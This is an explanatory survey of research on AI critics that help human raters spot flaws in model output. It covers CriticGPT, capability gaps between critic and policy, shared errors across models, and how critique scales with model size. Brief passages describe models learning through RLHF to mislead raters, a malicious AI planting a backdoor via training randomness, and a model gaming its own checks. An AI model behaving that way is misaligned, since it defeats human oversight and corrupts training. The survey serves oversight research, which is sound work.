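# How strong an AI critic must be, relative to the model it reviews, to help human raters

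## How an AI critic helps a human rater

An AI critic is a language model that reads a question and an answer, then writes down flaws in the answer. Developers build critics mainly to help the people who judge other models' output, because those judgements are used in training and people miss many flaws. This work is part of scalable oversight, which is research on methods that let people supervise models on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. Much of the work is about whether a critic still helps when it is weaker than the model it reviews, or only equally able, and whether the ability to criticise grows as fast as the ability to answer.

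Human judgements enter training mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides into four steps. First, people rank several outputs of a model. If more than one person ranked the same output, the developer merges their rankings. A second model, the reward model, then learns from the rankings to score any output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its outputs score higher.

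The reward model in this loop learns what people approved of, and nothing in the loop measures whether an answer is right. If people regularly overlook some kind of error, answers containing it score as well as sound ones. If the error also makes an answer look tidier or more confident, answers with the error score better, and training produces more of them. This concern motivated OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), an early account of using critics.

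In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped participants' stated preferences between texts, and the participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also trained reward models on partly corrupted labels. When half the labels were corrupted, choosing answers by reward score did no better than choosing at random, even though the scores kept rising.

It is less certain how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that people's error rate in judging answers about a story rose from 40.8% to 48.2% after the answering model was trained with a general-purpose reward model. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that the reward model never saw the story. The model in training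 saw such short extracts that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the experiments, without the human raters. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute the size of the effect.

The *policy* is the model whose answers are being judged, and it may later train on those judgements. The *judge* is the person or model that gives the final verdict, and a human judge is called a *rater*. The *critic* writes *critiques*, each stating a specific flaw in the answer. A *discriminator* reads the same question and answer but returns only a score for how likely the answer is to be flawed. Unlike this score, which a rater can only trust or ignore, a critique makes a specific claim that the rater can check.

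### One judgement, step by step

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) illustrates the process with CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. The policy, GPT-4, is asked to write a Python function that returns the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the folder "/safedir". Its solution converts the path to absolute form, uses Python's "startswith" to check whether the resulting text begins with "/safedir", and raises an error if it does not.

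A careful rater working alone could reasonably approve the answer. The code looks sound, and a comment above the test explains what it is for. A file inside the folder passes and "/etc/passwd" fails. The rater may even know the old trick of writing "/safedir/../etc/passwd" to climb out of a folder, but that fails too, because converting the path to absolute form removes the two dots.

The critic reads the task and the code. It quotes the line with "startswith" and comments that the test is insecure because users could get around it with symlinks or similarly named directories. It recommends using another Python function, "commonpath", instead.

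The rater can confirm the point about names with one example. The path "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" passes the test because it begins with "/safedir", but it lies in a different folder. Once someone has pointed out the line, the rater can see this without knowing anything about security. The mistake is also well known. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability* describes it in Java, where a prefix test without a trailing slash allows access to sibling directories, and rates its security severity 9.3 out of 10.

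Checking the symlink claim takes slightly more knowledge. A symlink is a file that redirects to another location. Converting a path to absolute form does not follow symlinks, so one inside the safe folder can lead anywhere. Python's "commonpath" does not follow them either, so the recommended repair fixes the sibling-folder flaw but not the symlink flaw. Confirming that the code is flawed therefore does not confirm that the repair is complete. This hardly affects the verdict, because the rater still marks the answer down or ranks it below one without the flaw, and the reward model learns from that ranking.

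The same critique contained other comments: that the function opens files only for reading, and that printing error messages might expose internal details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated how serious these were. So the rater has some sorting to do, and sorting takes time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, put the expected value of showing a comment into a formula. They developed OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, where the reader is a working programmer, but the reasoning carries over to a rater:

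*value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F*

Here *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* is the time saved by catching a bug, *V* is the time needed to check the comment, and *F* is the additional time a false alarm wastes. In an invented example, a caught bug saves 100 minutes and a false alarm wastes 10 minutes on top of the check. If checking takes 5 minutes, a comment is worth showing once it has a 14% chance of being right. If checking takes 50 minutes, it needs a 55% chance. An unreliable critic can therefore be useful when its comments are quick to check, and even a fairly good critic can be a nuisance when checking is slow.

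### Checking, finding and avoiding flaws

The case for critics is that confirming a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, and finding it is easier than producing an answer without it.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike first uses code to compare reviewing with and without a model's help. If a model identifies a line and an input that makes it fail, a person can check that case. Without that help, the person has to consider every line under every input. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years' experience with Python, but still took around fifty minutes per example to write their own critiques.

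*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model can understand a mistake and still make it, because recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. An author has to get every part right at once, while a critic has the finished text and needs to find only one part that is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues see the same difference in their code reviewer. Writing a correct code change often takes a broad search, but a few well-aimed hypotheses are enough to show that a change is wrong. Their reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs in their test set using a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code. The set held only bugs that people had already confirmed, so the result doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer and the people both missed.

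Computer science has a formal relative of this idea. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one is slow, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no quick method of solution at all. Saunders and colleagues use it as an analogy for training. If people can only demonstrate answers, a model learns to do what people can already do. If people evaluate answers, it can learn to solve problems whose solutions they can check. A critic extends the reach by one more step, to problems of the form:

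*there is an answer A such that, for every critique C, the rater finds C invalid.*

The rater has to judge only the critiques, not *A* as a whole. But the formal version assumes models with unlimited computing power, so "every critique" means every critique that exists. A real critic offers only the critiques it can find, and an answer whose flaws it can't find is accepted without objection. This is why the critic's strength relative to the model it reviews matters.

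Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* also defends the principle with everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because two committees can agree and both be wrong. The conference also rejects most submissions, so committees that rejected papers at random at the same rate would still agree more than half the time.

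### Where the argument fails

Checking work is not always easier than producing it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. Leike himself gives two exceptions. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but establishing that a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard, and signing one's name is easier than verifying a signature.

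Training on a rater's verdicts favours answers the rater cannot fault, so hard-to-check answers may turn up more often than they would by chance. Leike accepts that answers built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones. His example is a hidden backdoor that a malicious system plants in a new model by controlling only the randomness used in training. A reviewer who has never heard of this technique has no reason to check the randomness. He also doubts that checking is easier than producing when code is too dangerous to run before review, since rewriting the program from scratch might be less work than finding a concealed flaw.

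A more ordinary failure occurs when judging the critique takes the same expertise as judging the answer. Another of CriticGPT's published samples concerns a short encryption program. The comments include an objection to the name under which the program imports its encryption library and a warning that the code discards a tag meant to reveal tampering. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this program describes a nonexistent bug, but they don't say which. A rater who knows the library can work it out, but one who doesn't is no better able to judge the comments than the code. Saunders and colleagues expect the same problem on broad policy questions, where a critique of a climate plan may rest on economic claims that in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

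McAleese and colleagues also found this limit in an experiment. They gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems and twenty minutes to choose the correct one in each pair, without running the code. Critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspect an imbalance of effort, since they had sampled the policy many times to get a correct solution but generated only one critique per solution. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, June 2026) argues that the usual order has reversed for coding agents, and that reliably verifying that the output matches what the user intended is now harder than producing it.

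### Two trends and two gaps

As models improve, they make fewer and subtler mistakes, which are harder for a rater to find, but they also write better critiques. Saunders and colleagues describe these as competing trends. In their 2022 experiments on summaries, the improvement in critiques outweighed the growing difficulty of finding mistakes, though they saw no strong reason to think this pattern was fundamental. There are signs of the opposing trend in Trębacz and colleagues' results, where cutting the reviewer's thinking budget hurt its performance more on model-written code than on human-written code. Leike starts from the premise that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate without help does not rise with AI progress.

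Which trend wins may depend on the capability gap, the difference in ability between critic and policy. There are three cases.

- **The critic is weaker.** A developer might choose this because a small model is cheaper, or because an older one has earned more trust. It is not hopeless: in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) critiques from a weaker model improved a stronger model's answers, although there the reader of the critiques was the stronger model and not a person.
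- **The critic is equal.** OpenAI's code reviewer and the code writer it checks are the same underlying model with different tasks. Both should improve together, but they may also share blind spots, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks.
- **The critic is stronger.** This should be the easiest case for finding flaws, and it is unavailable where oversight matters most, since the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to review it.

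The gap between critic and judge is a separate matter. The critic's strength relative to the policy governs whether it finds the flaw. Its strength relative to the judge bears on whether the judge can follow the critique and tell it from a false one. A little arithmetic keeps the two apart. Let *r* be the share of flawed answers in which the critic reports the real flaw, *a* the share of those reports that the rater accepts, and *u* the share of flawed answers that the rater catches when the critic has reported nothing useful. The assisted rater then catches

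*r × a + (1 − r) × u*

of the flawed answers. Suppose a rater working alone catches 30%, and that reliance on the critic lowers *u* to 20%. A critic with *r* at 60% whose valid reports the rater accepts 80% of the time lifts the total to 56%. If the critiques are so obscure that the rater accepts only 30% of them, the total is 26%, which is worse than no critic at all.

A drop in *u* is a realistic worry. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 raters on safety-related questions. On the questions the model itself got wrong, where correction matters most, groups of three unassisted raters were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that saw a list of the model's candidate answers, with reasons. However, candidate answers are not critiques, and the study did not establish what caused the difference.

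The two gaps can also have opposing effects. A stronger critic should find more of a policy's flaws, which raises *r*, but the additional flaws are likely to be the subtle ones, which are the hardest for a rater to confirm.

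## Measuring the capability gap between critic and policy

The capability gap is the critic's score minus the policy's score on a stated measure, so a weaker critic has a negative gap. The gap depends on the measure, because two models can score far apart on one and equally on another.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The model's size, and roughly what it costs to run | The quality of its training |
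| Pretraining compute | Size and quantity of training text together | All training after the first stage |
| Fine-tuning loss | How well the model predicts held-out examples of the task | Which of its errors matter to a rater |
| Accuracy on the task | How often the model answers correctly | How well it recognises a wrong answer |
| General Elo | Broad standing against other models | Strength in one particular subject or role |
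| Accuracy at spotting flawed answers | How well the model separates sound answers from flawed ones | Whether it can name the flaw, and whether the rater needed the help |

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* reports the gap in both parameter count and accuracy. In one pair of models, the critic had 1.7 billion parameters and the policy had 8 billion. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the critic scored 40.0% and the policy 71.7%. The accuracy figures are more informative here because the critic was reviewing answers to those same problems, but they would not measure the gap in law or medicine.

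Within one family of models, size is a fair guide to capability. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, both as solvers, which answer questions, and as verifiers, which label answers correct or incorrect. Larger models were generally more accurate in both roles. But reasoning training raised the accuracy of Qwen3 solvers by an average of 35.4% and that of the older Qwen2.5 solvers by 8.2%, without changing their size.

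Pretraining compute, the number of operations spent on a model's first and longest stage of training, has the same weakness. Song and colleagues found that models gained more from checking their own answers as pretraining compute rose. Lu and colleagues found almost no gain in the newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, possibly because these models already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Fine-tuning loss does reflect later training, but losses can be compared only if both models predict the same text in the same vocabulary.

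General Elo avoids these technical problems by ranking models on results. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning the vote. Engels and colleagues call these ratings an imperfect proxy for general ability, partly because voters may reward answers that suit their taste. They also fitted separate ratings for a model's skill as an overseer.

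A single score may also hide differences between kinds of capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built one capability scale from many benchmarks, and the scale correlated at 0.93 with an established index across 504 models. The median correlation was only 0.73 on individual questions within five benchmarks, and the data did not establish whether capability has one dimension or several.

Accuracy at spotting flawed answers is the measure closest to a critic's job, but it covers two skills, telling whether an answer is flawed and naming the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests models on both, using a collection of correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and other subjects, with expert notes on the errors. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 at labelling solutions correct or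 flawed, but worse at naming the error, which is the skill a rater reading a critique depends on.

### When two measures disagree

The ranking of two models can reverse when they are compared on critiques instead of task accuracy. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had eight models set mathematics questions, answer each other's questions and criticise the answers. A much stronger model, GPT-5.4, then assessed the results. It judged 39% of GPT-4o's answers correct, compared with 16% of GPT-3.5's, but on critiques it agreed with GPT-4o 88% of the time and with GPT-3.5 95% of the time.

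The agreement rates do not show that GPT-3.5 is the better critic. The F1 scores published with them are those that result when nearly all cases fall into one class, so the rates are a poor measure of missed flaws. A critic that objected only to glaring errors could have a very high agreement rate. The models also criticised different sets of answers.

In *FindTheFlaws*, the ranking of o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 at naming errors reverses between coding and scientific reasoning, and the reversal does not depend on this kind of scoring.

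Training is one of several things besides general ability that affect what a critic can do. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, reasoning training made Qwen models better at answering questions and at verifying answers from other model families, but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

A critic's performance also depends on the information it is given. The best model in Recchia and colleagues' tests named the first error in 69.1% of the flawed science solutions. When o3 was also given the correct solution, it agreed with the experts on 78.5%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the mathematics results showed a similar pattern, with 87.4% without the correct solution and 90.5% with it. A critic with a reference answer may therefore outperform a more capable one without it.

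Tools can have a similar effect. A critic that can run code can test its suspicions before reporting them, which the same model could not do without that tool.

Thinking time also helps, as Trębacz and colleagues found when they cut their code reviewer's thinking budget, but it does not remove every error. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models, even at high reasoning effort, repeated nearly all the confident errors made by Jev, a model specialised for rubric judgements. Some of those errors may reflect unstated grading conventions, which more thinking would not uncover.

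The capability gap is therefore between two set-ups, and a model's name describes only part of each. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) favour comparing the whole configuration of AI agents, including instructions, memory and tools. A critic's configuration also includes the time it is allowed and the reference material it is given.

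### What a critic adds for a particular rater

None of these measures takes account of what the rater can already do. A critic that finds many flaws is of little use if the rater would have found the same ones. Its marginal value is the improvement it brings, less the cost of its false alarms:

*marginal value = (P<sub>with</sub> − P<sub>alone</sub>) − c × f*

Here *P<sub>with</sub>* is the rater's chance of catching a flaw with the critic's help, and *P<sub>alone</sub>* is the chance without it. *f* is the total number of false alarms, on both flawed and sound answers, divided by the number of flawed answers. *c* is the harm from one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of catching one flaw. This harm includes wasted time and any good answer the rater marks down by mistake.

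Consider an invented set of 100 flawed answers, each with one flaw. A rater working alone finds 50 of the flaws.

- **Critic A** finds 60 flaws, of which the rater would have found 45 anyway. It adds 15, for a total of 65.
- **Critic B** finds 40 flaws, of which the rater would have found 15 anyway. It adds 25, for a total of 75.

Critic B is weaker than critic A by any count of flaws found, but it helps this rater more. This remains true even if the rater accepts only 80% of the valid critiques about flaws they would have missed, as long as they still catch everything they would have caught alone. In that case, A adds 12 flaws to the rater's total and B adds 20.

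Overlap also affects the sum *r × a + (1 − r) × u*, in which *u* is the share of flaws the rater catches when the critic reports nothing useful. The rater finds 5 of the 40 flaws that critic A leaves unreported, so *u* is 12.5%. For critic B, the rater finds 35 of 60, so *u* is about 58%. *u* should therefore be measured separately for each critic.

False alarms can reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose that over the same 100 flawed answers, A raises 20 false alarms and B raises 60. If each false alarm does a tenth as much harm as a caught flaw does good, A's net benefit equals 13 caught flaws and B's equals 19. A becomes the better choice once a false alarm does more than a quarter as much harm as a caught flaw does good. With the more sceptical rater, that threshold is a fifth.

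Comparing the flaws a critic finds with those a rater finds alone gives only an estimate of how much the critic helps, because people may search less carefully when they know a critic is also looking. A more direct method is to have comparable raters judge the same flawed answers, some with the critic and some without.

Lu and colleagues use a similar measure for systems with no human rater, in which a solver keeps producing answers until a verifier accepts one. Their *verifier gain* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all the solver's answers that are correct. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything has a misleading accuracy of 90% but a gain of zero. Across 144 solver–verifier pairs, verifier gain predicted the improvement from resampling, and did so better when the solver had ten attempts than when it had three.

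In practice, the harm from false alarms can exceed the benefit of critiques. *RealCritic* (2025) tested critiques by their effect on the corrected solution. For most models criticising their own solutions, changes from wrong to right answers typically stayed below 5%, while changes from right to wrong often exceeded 10%. The harm might be smaller with a human rater, who can reject a bad critique.

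### How far models share errors

Critic A's problem was overlap with the rater. A critic can also overlap with the policy, which reduces the number of flaws it finds. For example, if both models have learned the same false claim about a drug, the critic is unlikely to flag an answer that relies on it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how alike two models are, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

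*CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

For observed agreement, take the probabilities that the two models assign to each option on a multiple-choice question, multiply them option by option and add the products. Then average over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. With *k* options per question, and with *p₁* and *p₂* as the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, it is:

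*p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (k − 1)*

The first term of chance agreement covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers questions where both happen to choose the same wrong option. If two models always put all their probability on one of four options and are each right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.42. A CAPA of zero means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less.

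An older measure, error consistency, counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, but it still includes agreement on right answers, so it does not measure shared mistakes alone. Tieman and Markou use a narrower measure, in which they leave out cases where both models are right and look for matching wrong answers in the rest.

Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to study models as judges. Nine judges graded other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice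 version of the questions (51% to 41%).

Part of the overall correlation comes from accuracy, because a capable judge resembles other capable models and should score them well. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and remained statistically significant. This is relevant to critics because a judge that accepts a familiar mistake fails at the same task as a critic that doesn't report it. But the researchers did not test written critiques or human raters.

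They then compared each of 130 models of varying accuracy with models from other developers in the same accuracy band. Similarity rose with capability. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in instruction-tuned models. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests, so it does not establish why models grow more alike or how far the trend extends to long answers.

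The concurrent paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) supports the trend. It found that when two models on a Stanford leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models shared more errors if they had the same developer or, where known, the same architecture. Even after allowing for such factors, more accurate models had more similar errors. This confirmation is only partly independent, because both studies also used the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

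Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, later tested much stronger models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For five smaller open-weight models, the average correlation was 0.20. The three stronger models come from different companies, so using another company's model as critic does not guarantee different errors.

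Some of that 0.56 correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models will appear to err together wherever the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting labels changed their estimate little, but they report this for open-weight judges, which make far more errors of their own. The three stronger models had a similar correlation of 0.60 on a second, harder dataset, where their accuracy was much lower, at 71%.

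Models' errors overlap similarly in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from separate research, so the comparison is rough.

### A critic built from the policy's own base model

Developers often have a practical reason to build a critic from the same base model as the policy, because that model is available and capable. The gap in parameter count and pretraining compute is then zero. The critic has also learned from the same initial text, and later training as a critic may not correct errors it learned from that text.

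Hossain and colleagues tested two judges that began as the same Qwen model and differed only in the random seed of their later training. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36–0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. In wider evidence on model families, judges from the same family shared more errors than unrelated judges on one dataset but fewer on another. A common origin is therefore a reason to suspect that two models may share errors, but the overlap needs to be measured on the task at hand.

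*EpiLens* (2026) reports errors by two sibling models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, which each labelled 122 research papers five times. Pro mislabelled the geography of 12 papers in at least one run, and Flash was correct in all five runs on only one of those 12. Pro mislabelled the paper type of 24, and Flash was consistently correct on 13 of them. A Flash critic that relied on its own labels could therefore help more with Pro's errors on paper type than with its errors on geography. These figures come from labelling rather than reviewing, and two models can err on the same paper in different ways.

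Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a solver from another model family. Verifiers accepted wrong answers more often the more closely the solver's answers resembled their own. Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. A critic built on the same base model as the policy may catch a calculation error, but it is less likely to catch a factual error that both models share.

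Choosing a critic that is more different can reduce overall accuracy if that critic is much less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. But on the same data, a majority vote of all eleven judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok.

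A majority vote counts weak judges' votes on every item, whereas a rater can ignore a weak critic on most answers and still benefit from the few flaws that only it reports, provided its false alarms are easy to dismiss. To choose between a critic built from the policy's base model and a weaker one from another family, a developer can run both on flawed answers from the policy and count the flaws that raters catch with each critic but miss without it.

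## Whether critique improves as fast as generation

Counting the flaws that raters catch with each critic shows which critic to use now, but whether critics will still help as policies improve depends on how quickly critique improves relative to generation. Saunders and colleagues ran the first direct test of this relationship in 2022. They trained models of several sizes both to answer questions and to criticise answers, then compared critics and policies across sizes.

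### The task and the models

Each question asked for a summary of what a passage says about one topic. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, mostly news. One question asked for the setting of a story about a quiet king who rarely gives orders. The answer was a medieval kingdom, but the critique pointed out that the story is set in a video game, since its hero is named at the end as "Minecraft Steve".

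The models learned by imitating paid labellers, who wrote summaries, marked whether a model's summary had flaws, wrote critiques of it, judged whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful, and rewrote flawed summaries. Each model learned all these tasks together, so the policy and the critic were a single network given different instructions. The critic should therefore have been able to recognise any mistake that the policy could. If the critic helps under these conditions, it can't be simply because it knows more than the policy.

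Saunders and colleagues ranked the five models by fine-tuning loss on the summarisation tasks, for which all five had the same training data. Parameter count would have been a poor way to rank them because they were pretrained on different text.

### Eight critiques and a planted flaw

Before comparing sizes, the researchers checked whether critiques from their best model helped people at all. Raters had to list as many flaws in a summary as they could find. The summaries came from three sources: the best model, a person doing the task honestly, and the same person deliberately hiding a hard-to-spot flaw. Raters judged each kind with and without the critiques, and a different rater took each of the six conditions.

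Raters with help saw up to eight critiques, with duplicates removed, starting with those the model itself rated most helpful. They could adopt a critique with one click and edit it. The passages were longer than those in the training data so that help could make more of a difference.

In one case that OpenAI published, the question was what happened to a character called Yafa in the winter of 1990. The misleading summary had soldiers coming for Yafa's mother. The model's critique correctly objected that they took her father. An unaided rater caught this flaw too, so the critique was valid but added nothing in that instance. Across the experiment, though, help made a clear difference:

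| | Without help | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of raters' critiques that were valid, on misleading summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The planted flaws are the best evidence here, because the person who hid each flaw knew what it was and could check whether a rater had found it. Each of the two percentages has a standard error of five points, so the 18-point difference between them is about two and a half times its own standard error if they are treated as independent. Help from the AI critic did not noticeably lower the share of valid critiques, which suggests that raters weren't simply accepting whatever they saw.

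The model-written summaries are closer to real use, and the same model wrote and critiqued them. Raters given critiques found fault more often and gave lower ratings, but because nobody knew the summaries' true flaws, this could mean that the raters judged better or only that they were more critical. Most of the additional critiques concerned minor flaws and missing content, with smaller increases in critiques of serious flaws and inaccuracies.

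Showing raters more critiques helped them more and added little time. In an earlier trial, raters wrote 0.74 critiques per summary unaided, 1.06 when shown four critiques and 1.31 when shown eight. They took about six minutes in every case.

### Critic size against policy size

All the help in that experiment came from the largest model, so it can't show how helpfulness changes with model size. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues paired critics and policies of different sizes and asked people whether each critique was helpful. The results form a grid, with larger critics towards the top and larger policies towards the right. Each cell gives the share of flawed answers for which the critique was helpful.

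Helpful critiques became more common as the critic grew (moving up a column of the grid) and less common as the policy grew (moving right along a row). Small critics at the bottom right were therefore at a double disadvantage, because they had to find flaws in large policies' answers, which were the hardest to fault. Large critics reviewing small policies' answers, at the top left, had the easiest job.

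The diagonal from bottom left to top right holds the cases of self-critique, where critic and policy are the same size. Moving up it helps in one way and hurts in the other. Write *h(c, p)* for the share of helpful critiques when a critic of size *c* reviews a policy of size *p*. The change from one model to the next size up is then:

*h(c+1, p+1) − h(c, p) = [h(c+1, p+1) − h(c, p+1)] − [h(c, p) − h(c, p+1)]*

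The first bracket is the larger critic's gain over the old critic on the new policy's answers. The second is what the old critic loses when it reviews the new policy instead of the old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old critic is helpful on 40% of the old policy's flawed answers and 32% of the new policy's, while the new critic is helpful on 50% of the new policy's. The better critic adds 18 points and the better policy subtracts 8, so the rate of helpful self-critique rises by 10 points.

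In the summarisation experiment, increasing the critic's size improved critiques by more than increasing the summariser's size made summaries harder to critique, so larger models were better at critiquing their own summaries. OpenAI described this as scale improving critique-writing more than summary-writing, but the result does not compare the growth of the two skills in a common unit.

Larger models also gave fewer flawed answers to criticise. The share of answers in which raters found no flaw was under 15% for the worst models and over 30% for the best. Larger models' self-critiques were still helpful more often, even when answers with no apparent flaws were included.

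These shares depend on how thoroughly raters look for flaws, since an answer may have flaws that a rater misses. In the assistance experiment, which used longer passages, unaided raters found no flaws in 46% of the best model's summaries, compared with 22% for raters who had critiques.

Each model also revised its own summaries, with or without a critique. Small models gained little or nothing from either method, while large models improved. Critiques gave an advantage over direct revision only when the model generated several and used the one it rated most helpful. The best versions won only around 60% of comparisons with the original summary in OpenAI's chart. Producing eight direct revisions and picking the best may have worked better still. These results support the finding that larger models make better use of criticism, but they don't show that writing a critique is the best use of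 the computation.

### Doubts about the rising diagonal

Raters can mark a critique as helpful even when the flaw it identifies is minor. Saunders and colleagues drew samples at random from their largest model, and one is an answer about human rights that contains the phrase "foremost principals". All five critiques of the answer concern that misspelling. The rater marked three as helpful and rejected the other two, which proposed adding a letter. A critic that became better at proofreading would also move up the diagonal.

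The grid also includes only answers in which a rater had found something to criticise, so it leaves out the flaws that people never notice, which are the ones they most need a critic to find. The planted flaws avoid this problem, but the researchers tested only their largest model on them, so the experiment does not measure how the ability to find hidden flaws changes with scale.

Saunders and colleagues were cautious about whether the trend was fundamental. The results were less consistent on four artificial tasks, including adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order, where a program could check every critique exactly. They also noted that their training data held more critiques of larger models' answers, which could have favoured the upper end of the diagonal, although they thought the effect was minimal.

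They also didn't use reinforcement learning. Their policies were trained to imitate people, not to win raters' approval, so they had no particular incentive to hide flaws. The critics were also trained to imitate people, and were unlikely to write anything a labeller would not have written. The researchers didn't know whether the trend would hold if both policy and critic were trained with reinforcement learning. McAleese and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, but they worked on code and did not repeat this grid.

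The task was also easy. People needed at most about ten minutes to judge a summary, so critiques had little room to help, and a positive result may not carry over to work that raters can't judge alone. Most measurements had no ground truth beyond the raters' own judgments, and raters agreed with each other about 75% of the time when comparing two answers or two critiques. Counting helpful critiques also misses any flaws that a model detects but doesn't explain.

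### The same grid on other tasks

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, built a similar grid from Google's PaLM-2 models. Each critic analyzed an answer in writing and then judged it correct or incorrect. The researchers scored only this verdict, against a known solution, so the results don't depend on raters' opinions, but they also don't measure the quality of the written critique.

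Larger critics were generally good at judging smaller models' answers, as in the summarisation study. How well models judged their own answers depended on the task. Larger models did this more accurately on school mathematics problems, but models of every size did about as well as guessing on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. All of them struggled with code, which they had to judge without running it.

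The researchers' explanation is that a second look can catch a slip in arithmetic but not a misconception. If they are right, whether critique improves as fast as generation depends on the kind of error.

Critics were also less accurate on questions where the model's repeated answers disagreed with each other. This is a problem for oversight, because the model is most likely to be wrong on those questions.

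### Verification and pretraining compute

By 2024 researchers could test many more models, though mostly by replacing the human rater with an answer key. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, asked how much a model gains from checking its own work. The model answers each question 128 times, scores every answer, and discards those with low scores. The resulting rise in accuracy, called the *generation-verification gap*, is the same quantity as Lu and colleagues' verifier gain. Its drawback for comparing sizes is that a policy with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point, however good the verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

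*relative gap = gap / (1 − accuracy of all the answers)*

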